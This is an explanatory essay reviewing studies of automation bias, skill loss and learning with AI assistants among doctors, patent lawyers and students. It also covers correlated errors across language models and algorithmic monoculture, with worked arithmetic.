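In Dratsch's study of radiologists, the most experienced readers were only 2.6 points ahead of the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but 25.7 points ahead when it was wrong. A hospital that tracked results only while the tool was working well would have concluded that its novices had nearly caught up. An experiment with patent lawyers, cited by Riva and colleagues, found a related pattern. Juniors gained more from AI than seniors did while they had it, but not on a later task without it.

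In cases of cancer, the early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet they had some sense of when it was wrong, rating their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. The advanced residents' ratings were 1 and 5. Either the early-stage residents' doubts were too weak, or they did not know what else to do.

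Neither comparison shows how the same people did on these cases without advice. Part of the decline may therefore come from the AI not giving novices the right answer, rather than from novices abandoning a right answer of their own. The resident study is also small, with only 25 answers behind each percentage for cancer cases.

Training people to use AI does not always prevent such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' top diagnosis was right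 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other physicians. The course was not enough to prevent this gap, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every physician had taken it.

### Experts follow bad advice too

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the advanced residents' accuracy hardly fell. Differences between the two tasks may explain some of this gap. The residents read a list of findings that plainly contradicted the AI's estimate, whereas the radiologists had to find the evidence in an image after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

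Experts also seem to defer to wrong advice when it comes with what looks like evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians, all but three of them past residency, answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers, but in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

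Most of those reversals happened when the physician thought a source supported the AI. The physicians were specialists who had just answered correctly, yet they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI. When they saw no support in the sources, they kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been readier to see support for it.

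Pathologists changed their answers less often, but their changes were no more accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-assisted estimates of whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. The pathologists switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of them, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

Expertise gives little protection against wrong advice when it provides no separate way to check it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered,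 so they could have worked out that the labels were meaningless.

The physicians mostly didn't notice that the AI's labels were wrong. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and afterward rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the true figure was 50 for both. Because they treated the second group less often, they also saw fewer recoveries in it, which could have made the labels look right. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the experiment. The physicians averaged 13 years in practice, but the disease was invented and they had no other facts about the patients, so their experience gave them no basis for questioning the labels. The result is also some evidence against the idea that feedback alone will teach people when a tool is wrong.

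*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to dismiss good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring background made teaching decisions with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed the AI more often, so they accepted more of its errors but also scored higher overall. Most groups scored below 80% and would have done better by accepting all of its advice. A firm that judged its staff by these overall scores would have preferred the people who were worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

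### Do better tools make errors harder to catch?

A little arithmetic shows why following everything can be so hard to beat. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of right advice that a worker follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that she rejects. If she gets the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice, and a wrong answer whenever she rejects right advice, then

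share of right answers = p × f + (1 − p) × r

Following everything gives a share of *p*. Being selective beats that only if

r / (1 − f) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is how many times as readily she rejects wrong advice as right advice. If the tool is right 75% of the time, this ratio must be more than three for her overruling to raise the average. It must be more than nine if the tool is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 if it is right 99% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the ratio was about 1.6 for people with the fullest display. As tools improve, fewer workers will know enough to raise the average by overruling them, and a sensible novice may stop looking for errors.

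However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Checking for a missed security breach is worthwhile even if the tool almost never misses one. But the worker again needs judgment to recognize which suggestions could do that much damage.

Errors that are harder to catch don't necessarily do more harm in total. If a tool is wrong ten times in 100 and workers catch half its errors, five get through. If a better tool is wrong once in 100, only one gets through even if workers catch none. Customers would normally be better off with the second tool, but they could be worse off if its remaining errors were much more serious, or if the firm had come to rely on workers to catch them.

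A tool's record on familiar cases can also give workers too much confidence in it on new ones. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with access to medical sources correctly answered 93% of questions from existing dermatology exams and datasets, but 80.5% of questions from case reports published after its training. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the case-report questions required written answers rather than multiple choice. Still, a physician who had seen the tool answer only the exam and dataset questions would have had little warning of the lower score.

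*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical consultations, notes that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept errors without noticing them. That is plausible, but the experiments with planted errors don't test it, because they didn't compare more and less accurate tools. They also used far more errors than a good assistant would make. The later mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, and half the recommendations for one group of physicians in Pakistan were wrong. People who see that many mistakes may well become suspicious. A support agent who reads 50 suggestions a day from an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 would see about one bad suggestion in a month of work, and might not recognize it.

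## What can workers do once the assistant is taken away?

A worker needs some skill of her own to catch the one bad suggestion in a month, and the surest way to measure that skill is to take the assistant away. Outages did this by accident at the support desk. They showed that agents kept some of their speed, but not whether their answers were right. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for about three months, then had all the lawyers correct a badly flawed draft without AI. Lawyers with seven or more years' experience did better if they had used the assistant, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not.

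### Three months of drafting with AI

A patent application describes an invention, and its "claims" define what the patent protects. Small wording choices can matter a great deal. Suppose a lawyer writes in an application for a bicycle lock that the bar "must" be steel. This may be true of the inventor's prototype, but a rival could make the same lock in titanium and argue that the patent doesn't cover it. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice before they can write claims that hold up in court.

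*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the experiment, reports that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly do patent work for Google and that 11 took part. These firms put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the onboarding. Within each firm, the researchers randomly assigned lawyers to two groups, balanced by experience. In total, 90 lawyers got the assistant and 43 worked with their existing legal software. The lawyers earned their contracted hourly rate for time spent on the test tasks, so they had no financial reason to rush.

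The assistant was InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google Labs. It could rewrite a selected sentence, insert text that fit the document, look for inconsistencies, and comment on a draft as an editor, expert or reader would. During the trial, its main chat model changed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's general models. The experiment therefore shows what lawyers learned from working with AI, but not whether the habits of a firm's best lawyers spread to the rest.

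| When | Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 days in | Draft part of a patent | Only the group with the assistant | 35 and 70 |
| About 90 days in | Draft part of a patent for a different invention, a harder task | Only the group with the assistant | 31 and 67 |
| About 90 days in | Correct a flawed draft | Nobody | 29 and 62 |

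Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on legal enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping the claims as broad and flexible as the patent office's rules allow. The researchers expressed score differences in units of the standard deviation among lawyers without the assistant.

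Lawyers with the assistant wrote better drafts, by 0.34 SD at the first test (about 10 percentile points, by the researchers' conversion) and 0.38 SD at the second. Juniors gained more than seniors, as weaker workers did in most of the earlier experiments. The advantage hardly grew over 80 days of practice with the tool, but the two tests used different tasks, so the figures are hard to compare.

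### Why correcting a draft is a test of judgment

Redlining is lawyers' term for marking corrections on an existing document. For this task, the lawyers received a fictitious patent draft, written by AI and full of errors in substance and style. They corrected its title, field, background, summary and claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

Redlining is a fair measure of judgment because the lawyers had to recognize what was wrong in a draft they hadn't seen before, without any warnings. They couldn't paste in an answer, and remembering earlier answers would not have been enough. The task also resembles real work, in which patent lawyers check one another's documents for what they call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow a patent, and boasts that could make it fail in court. The researchers think the task requires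 judgment close to what senior lawyers normally exercise without AI.

A lawyer could memorize a list of forbidden words, but would still have to know which limits the invention needs and which came from careless drafting. If the bicycle lock works only because of a property of steel, for example, a claim that also covers titanium may include locks that don't work.

The task is easier than everyday oversight in that the lawyers knew to look for errors and there were many to find. It doesn't show whether they would notice a single mistake in an otherwise good draft after reviewing dozens like it. The graders also marked overall quality instead of counting errors caught and good passages made worse, so a lawyer who missed a serious flaw could make up some marks by writing clearly.

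### Experienced lawyers improved and juniors did not

Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 SD higher on redlining than seniors who had not, according to Park. Junior lawyers showed no average difference, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low scores. Some may have learned a good deal with the assistant, while others learned less than they would have without it.

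This result compares juniors who used the assistant with juniors who spent the same months working without it. Both groups may have improved, but neither improved measurably more than the other, so the result does not show that AI stopped juniors from learning. The juniors with AI produced much better drafts during those months and were, on average, no worse at redlining afterward. However, they did not gain the extra judgment that their better drafts might have suggested.

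Autor's explanation is that people need a foundation to build on. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in written answers for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skill. He also warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

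This may happen because a drafting assistant gives a lawyer a lot of text to review. A senior lawyer who reads that the lock's bar "must" be steel notices the mistake, fixes it, and gets a little more practice at reviewing. A junior who has used the tool for just as long reads the same sentence, sees nothing wrong, and moves on without getting that practice.

The seniors may have improved simply because they had learned what kinds of mistakes to expect from an AI, which wrote the flawed draft and whose text they had been reading for three months. That skill is useful for anyone who supervises AI, but it is narrower than better legal judgment. A redlining test on drafts written by junior lawyers would help to distinguish better legal judgment from familiarity with AI mistakes.

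The time limit may also have helped the group with AI. Lawyers had four hours for the second drafting task and the redlining together. If AI let them finish drafting sooner, they would have had more time and energy for redlining. This could also explain why only seniors gained, if they saved more time, perhaps by checking the AI's text more quickly. Giving redlining its own time limit, on a different day, would have removed the problem.

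### How much the patent trial can prove

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the redlining task. The share who finished was about the same with the assistant (69%) as without it (67%), so the tool doesn't seem to have caused people to drop out. But the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between the groups. For example, if struggling juniors kept going with AI but gave up without it, comparing the finishers would understate how much the assistant helped.

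The number of juniors is a more serious weakness. Only 24 of them did the redlining, and just seven of those had worked without the assistant. A rough margin of error for the difference between two groups, in SDs, is

margin ≈ 2 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. For 7 and 17 juniors, this gives 0.9 SD in either direction. An average difference of about zero is therefore compatible with a large gain, a large loss or no effect at all. For the 22 seniors without the assistant and the 45 with it, the margin is about 0.5 SD, which is slightly larger than their reported gain of 0.45. Adjusting for differences between firms or individuals could narrow these margins, but it can't make seven people very informative.

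By the same arithmetic, the margin of error on the difference between the seniors' gain and the juniors' is about 1 SD, more than twice the difference itself. So there is moderate evidence that experienced lawyers learned something, but much weaker evidence that they learned more than juniors did. Autor's "skill-disequalizer" hypothesis is reasonable, but the trial is too small to establish it.

The wider spread of juniors' scores is just as uncertain. With seven people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds of the measured value to more than twice it. A few lawyers' good or bad luck could have made the juniors without AI look unusually alike.

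Grading also adds some noise. The correlation between two graders' scores for the same work was between 0.47 and 0.59, so experienced attorneys evidently don't always agree on what a good patent looks like. Averaging two graders' scores helps, but disagreement between them would still account for about a quarter to a third of the variation in the average. That makes real differences harder to detect, especially in a small group.

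The original plan would have dealt with some of these problems. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial in which up to 350 participants would redline drafts at the start and again three months later, but they redlined only at the end. Without an early score, the researchers can't tell which lawyers improved, and a chance difference in skill between the groups at the outset would look like an effect of the tool. The researchers mentioned comparing junior and expert lawyers in the public plan, before they saw the results, but did not specify the seven-year cutoff. They took it from industry practice, on the advice of Google's in-house lawyers.

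Google ran and paid for the trial, and Autor's six co-authors are Google employees. Google was also a client of the law firms. According to the registered plan, the group with the tool was twice as large partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals". These facts are good reasons to want an independent replication, particularly of the better drafts and the seniors' gain, which reflect well on the product. They give less reason to doubt the juniors' result, since a company has little to gain from reporting that its tool taught them nothing extra.

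### Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it

Riva and colleagues distinguish "deskilling", losing a skill one already has, from "never-skilling", failing to acquire it. The distinction affects what researchers need to measure. If junior lawyers fail to develop judgment because an assistant does their drafting, there will be no decline in their skills to observe.

Suppose a worker's skill changes like this each month:

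next month's skill = this month's skill + gain from practice − forgetting

Suppose an expert has a skill of 80 and gains 2 points a month from practice, which balances what she forgets. If a tool takes over all her practice, her skill falls to 68 after six months. A novice with a skill of 20 would normally gain a net 5 points a month and reach 50 in the same period. If the tool takes over her practice and she has too little skill to forget much, she stays at about 20.

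Compared with their earlier performance, the expert has lost 12 points and the novice has lost none. But the novice is 30 points below where she would have been had she practiced without the tool. This gap shows up only when she is compared with novices who did, which is why the patent trial's seven juniors without AI matter so much. A firm that gives every new employee the same assistant will have no such comparison group.

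The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Riva and colleagues describe a study at several medical centers where doctors began routinely using AI to detect adenomas. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterward. If the two groups of patients were similar, then in six of every 100 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

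But the study was observational, meaning nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. Once a clinic has an AI detector, staff may skip it for patients they consider less likely to have adenomas. Workloads or staff may also have changed. The decline is large enough to worry about, but it doesn't prove that AI caused doctors to lose skill.

Even if working with AI did make experienced doctors worse, that doesn't conflict with experienced lawyers getting better after working with it, because the two tests measured different skills. The doctors' AI did the looking, and their test measured how well they looked without it. The lawyers' AI, InFlow, mostly helped with writing, and their test measured how well they corrected someone else's writing. InFlow could also criticize a draft, but the lawyers still had to decide which of its text and comments to accept.

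The researchers didn't test whether the lawyers could still write a good patent from scratch, which would have required a drafting task without AI at the end of the three months. The lawyers' drafting could have got worse over that time while their reviewing got better. That might not matter much if AI will do most drafting from now on, but it would matter a great deal if lawyers learn what a good claim looks like by writing bad ones and having a senior colleague correct them.

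In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry may not match their actual risk, since people can be poor judges of their own abilities, as the players in the board-game experiment were.

### Whether the AI gives answers or help with finding them

Experiments on learning are more encouraging about novices than the patent trial is, but their results conflict sharply. Riva and colleagues summarize the experiments in the table below. Most took place in education and lasted much less than three months.

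| People | What they used | What they had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students | A GPT-4 tutor without restrictions | Scored 17% lower on an exam without AI |
| Other students in the same experiment | A version that gave hints instead of solutions | Avoided most of that loss |
| 52 software developers | An AI assistant while learning a programming library | Scored about 50% on a quiz, against 67% without AI |
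| 117 university students | ChatGPT while writing essays, in one of several groups | Wrote better essays but knew no more about the subject than other groups |
| Undergraduates | Ordinary generative AI | Scored 0.27 SD higher on a test without AI |
| 194 physics undergraduates | An AI tutor designed to make students work through the material | Learned more, in less time, than in a class taught in a similar way |

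In the high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the same underlying AI had different effects depending on how it helped. Students with the unrestricted tutor had practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI. If students without AI averaged 50 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, students with this tutor would have averaged 74 on the practice and about 42 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the class was doing unusually well.

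The version that gave hints prevented most of the harm. Students could not choose their version, so the difference can't be due to keener students preferring hints. This difference is the clearest evidence here that developers can change how much people learn by changing what the assistant offers. However, the hints do not seem to have made students much better than those who practiced alone.

An assistant that suggests a complete reply is closer to the unrestricted tutor. One that offered hints might instead prompt a support agent to work out which faults would produce the customer's symptoms. A customer who wants to log in would then wait longer for help, and a firm can't ask customers to wait while its staff learn. Schools have an easier choice because practice problems are meant for learning.

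People also differ in what they ask the assistant for. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with developers, those who asked about concepts or for explanations tended to do better on the quiz. Contractor and Reyes, who found the 0.27 SD gain among undergraduates, report that students kept their gains a week later, and that these later gains were larger for those who had used AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them.

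These results don't show that telling workers to ask for explanations would work, though it would be easy to do. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or known more to begin with. Someone who already understands the library can ask a better question about it. To separate the effect of asking from these existing differences, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to request explanations, then check that they had read them.

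Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice, as the experiment on displaying more of an AI's evidence showed. An explanation helps a worker learn if it gives her something to check on the next case. An agent who reads "Ask whether colleagues can log in, because that distinguishes an outage from a problem with one account" can work out when the question is unnecessary, whereas "This reply has worked well in similar chats" gives her only a reason to trust the tool.

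### Examples can teach without much effort

The "coach not crutch" writing study by Lira and colleagues (2025) suggests that people can learn from AI without working hard. People practiced writing cover letters with or without AI and later took a writing test without it. Those who had practiced with AI improved more, even though they had put in less effort. People who only saw a good AI-written example learned about as much as those who had practiced with the tool.

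A finished cover letter can teach people something, even though finished answers seem to have harmed high-school students, because much of what makes a letter good is visible in it. A reader can see that the letter opens with a relevant achievement and isn't too long, then do the same in her own. A finished solution to a school problem may show every step without showing how to decide which method a new problem needs.

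Patents look more like school problems in this respect. A good claim may avoid the word "must", and a novice will not notice its absence, while a senior lawyer can tell which alternatives the writer avoided and why. This may partly explain why seniors could learn from AI drafts when juniors could not, although the numbers are too small for this to be more than a guess.

The top agents' chats at the support desk showed both manner and judgment. A novice may pick up the habit of recapping the problem just by sending a top agent's recaps, without learning why the agent drops a password reset when another company's invoices appear. Copying could therefore be a poor way to learn a top performer's judgment, even if it teaches her manner well.

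### Trying before seeing the answer

The timing of help may matter as well as its content. If an agent decides what she would ask next before she sees the assistant's suggestion, she can compare the two questions. If they differ, she knows that at least one deserves a second look. If she sees the suggestion first, she may never find out whether she would have thought of it herself.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how workers develop expertise, describes an experiment in which people could suspend judgment instead of committing to an answer. They did so 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people more careful both with and without AI, but those with AI still suspended judgment far less often. The experimenters concluded that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgment.

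The experimenters chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the result may not apply to a good assistant. Suspending judgment is also less useful when reliable advice is available. But the support desk's assistant, like the experiment's AI, showed its suggestions without being asked, so its agents may have had similarly few occasions to admit to themselves that they did not know the answer.

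Unwillingness to keep trying could explain some results that look like lost skill. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. The researchers gave some of them an AI assistant and took it away after about ten minutes. Those people then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had been asking it for answers instead of hints. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, but they may have found it discouraging to go back to working alone. If so, an outage at a support desk would also be an imperfect test of what agents had learned.

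In the patent trial, lawyers with the assistant also lost it just before redlining, yet the seniors among them scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had never had it. If losing the tool discouraged them, their gain in skill may have been larger than that. Discouragement could also have hidden a gain among juniors. A test a week later, with no AI task beforehand, would better measure what each group could do.

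A 2026 trial with law students compared early and late AI help more directly. The students played law-firm associates working on an unfamiliar subject. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog on the use of AI in law, one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, starting with synthesizing the legal sources. The other group used it only as a final editor, so they first had to make sense of the sources themselves. This comparison is closer to the choice most firms now face than one between AI and no AI, because both groups got help with the finished work.

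Daniel Schwarcz, one of the trial's researchers, thinks lawyers are better prepared to use AI than many of them realize. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he recommends asking it about counterarguments, much as a lawyer would question a witness or prepare for a judge. That is good advice for someone who can tell a strong counterargument from a weak one, but a first-year associate may need to learn to do so by arguing cases herself.

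Trying first is most useful when the worker then finds out why her answer was wrong. A junior lawyer who drafts a claim badly and replaces it with the AI's version may learn little more than one who used the AI immediately. If she had to explain the difference between the two versions to a colleague, she would have to work out which words matter. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, suggests asking employees to explain their reasoning or review a prepared example before they consult an assistant. The patent trial did not test whether that would help juniors, but it would be simple to add to the next trial.

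Practice of this kind conflicts with getting the most work done today. *The Capability Transfer* points out that when advice is usually right, following it can be rational in every single decision, even though the worker loses the practice that would have made her an expert. A new support agent has no reason to regret sending a good suggestion in any particular chat. Only her employer can set aside some chats in which the assistant waits for her answer, and the employer would have to accept that those chats will take longer.

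## Does everyone start making the same mistakes?

Having agents handle some chats before the assistant answers might also keep them from all relying on one source. If a hundred agents take advice from the same assistant, one wrong suggestion can reach customers of all hundred. But agents can sound alike or make the same choice without sharing an error.

Agents' messages became more similar at the support desk that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which is evidence about their style, and perhaps about their choices, but not about their errors. Two agents may open with the same friendly sentence but then make different choices, one resetting the customer's password and the other reporting an outage. Two other agents may word their replies quite differently and both reset the password. That is a good choice if the customer has mistyped it, so the agents share an error only if the reset is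 wrong, as it would be for the customer who sees another company's invoices.

Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together correlated errors. Some correlation exists even without AI, because agents who read the same outdated manual will give the same wrong answer, and everyone is more likely to get a hard case wrong. An assistant matters here only if it changes the strength of that correlation.

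### The same average, with a different pattern

Suppose 100 agents each err on 5% of cases. If all of them answered the same question, an average of five would get it wrong, however their errors are related. The relation affects how far the number strays from five:

Var = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of an error, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. With 100 agents and a 5% error rate, n p (1 − p) is 4.75. If ρ is 0.3, the part in square brackets is 30.7, so Var is about 146 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 12.

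| How agents err | ρ | Average errors per case | SD | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent errs independently | 0 | 5 | 2 | Between 1 and 9 agents are wrong |
| The assistant is wrong on 15% of cases, and each agent independently catches two-thirds of its errors | 0.3 | 5 | 12 | Nobody is wrong in 85% of cases, and about 33 agents are wrong in the rest |
| Everyone copies an assistant that is wrong on 5% of cases | 1 | 5 | 22 | Nobody is wrong in 95% of cases, and all 100 are wrong in the rest |

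If every error costs $100 and the costs simply add up, the average cost is $500 per case in all three rows, so a firm has little reason to care which row it is in. The row matters if many errors at once do more damage than the same number spread out. Staff can correct five wrong answers about payroll tax in a week, but they may not cope with a hundred customers who have all filed the wrong form.

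In the middle row, if agents stopped checking the assistant, the average would triple to 15 errors per case, and all of them would be shared.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of 40 AI suggestions were wrong, allows a rough estimate of ρ. The least experienced readers erred on about 80% of cases when the suggestion was wrong and 20% when it was right. If nothing else linked their errors, this difference alone would give a ρ of about 0.32. For the most experienced readers, who erred on about 55% and 18%, ρ would be about 0.14. So the novices erred more often, and their errors were probably more strongly correlated too. But a good assistant would be wrong much less often. If only 1% of the suggestions had been wrong, the novices' ρ would have been about 0.02, because they would have made nearly all their errors when the suggestion was right.

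Correlation matters most when people rely on one another to catch mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each err on 10% of cases and the firm goes with the majority. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and judge independently, their majority decision is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three take their answer from one source that is also wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the firm is paying for two reviewers who add nothing. If they copy that source in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time.

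### Would different assistants make different mistakes?

Giving a firm's three reviewers assistants from three different companies helps less than one might expect, because different language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the models had picked the same wrong option. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models' answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

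Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys the three best models may therefore get less variety than one that buys three mediocre ones, although it will also get fewer errors.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often fall for the same ones. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those seven questions were flawed or had more than one right answer.

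Raw agreement is misleading for another reason, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. Their results match 82% of the time by chance. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

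error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, or half the possible excess over chance. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They still found that models' mistakes grew more similar as capability increased.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a stricter standard to 38 newer models. For each pair of models, they used the errors of all the other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, then measured how much more often the pair went wrong together than that estimate predicted. The average was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. Some of this agreement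 may only reflect questions that are hard for every model.

Their results also show that how similar two models' answers seem is a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. The researchers asked the same models open-ended questions and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Pairs of models whose answers were closest in meaning scored 0.141 for shared errors, and pairs whose answers were furthest apart scored 0.139. A measure based on file compression predicted shared errors better. If two texts follow similar patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. After the researchers adjusted for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. So a firm that picks a second assistant because its answers seem different can't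 assume it will make different mistakes.

Shared errors are also hard for an AI checker to find, because a model that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

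### How better advice can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when firms all adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with one crop, which a single disease can destroy, but a monoculture of algorithms can do harm without any such disaster.

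A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one strong and two weak. The algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 14%. Each firm's own staff rank her first 60% of the time and second 20%, and the two staffs err independently. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and the other then takes the highest candidate left on its list. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

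| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own staff** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 50.4% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm regardless of what the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then hires the strong candidate 42% of the time, compared with 44% if both had relied on their own staff. The loss comes from cases where the firm that chooses first overlooks her. The second firm would then pick her 70% of the time if its staff judged independently, but only 47% of the time if it used the same ranking as the first.

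The harm in this example is small, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much one kind of hiring market can lose through shared advice or other selfish behavior, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. The result may not hold in other models of monoculture.

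Averages can still hide what happens to particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm ranked real résumés with a language model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20% of applicants had no interviews. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture, where firms share an algorithm, can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and the applicants the algorithm ranks highly get several offers to choose from.

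Like the rejected applicant, a support customer who tries again may get the same result. If she doubts an answer and contacts the desk a second time, another agent using the same assistant may repeat it, and she may take the repetition as confirmation.

### Evidence that people's work becomes more alike

In the best-known experiment on similarity, Doshi and Hauser gave some of 293 writers story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 other people rated the stories. As Riva and colleagues summarize it, the ideas made individual stories more creative but made the stories more similar to one another. The experiment is evidence only about style and choices, because a story can't be wrong in the way that tax advice can.

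Such experiments may overstate the effect if participants have no reason to be different. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this with 200 people who wrote short stories and 400 who wrote sales pitches for a camera. They randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI assistant, and offered them bonuses for either originality or technical quality. In the originality groups, only the most unusual entries earned a bonus.

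The AI's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People revised them a good deal, which restored much of the variety. In the larger trial, people with AI wrote more varied pitches when the bonus was for originality, on six of the seven main measures. The difference was in the same direction in the smaller trial, but could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, people with AI did not match the variety of people without it, and the technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower. A theoretical paper, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), similarly concludes that competition increases variety, but not to the level that would be best for society.

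People who were rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, so practice with the tool doesn't seem to restore variety by itself. A support desk pays bonuses for speed and solved problems, and its customers don't want original answers about payroll, so a bonus for reporting a wrong suggestion would suit it better than one for being different.

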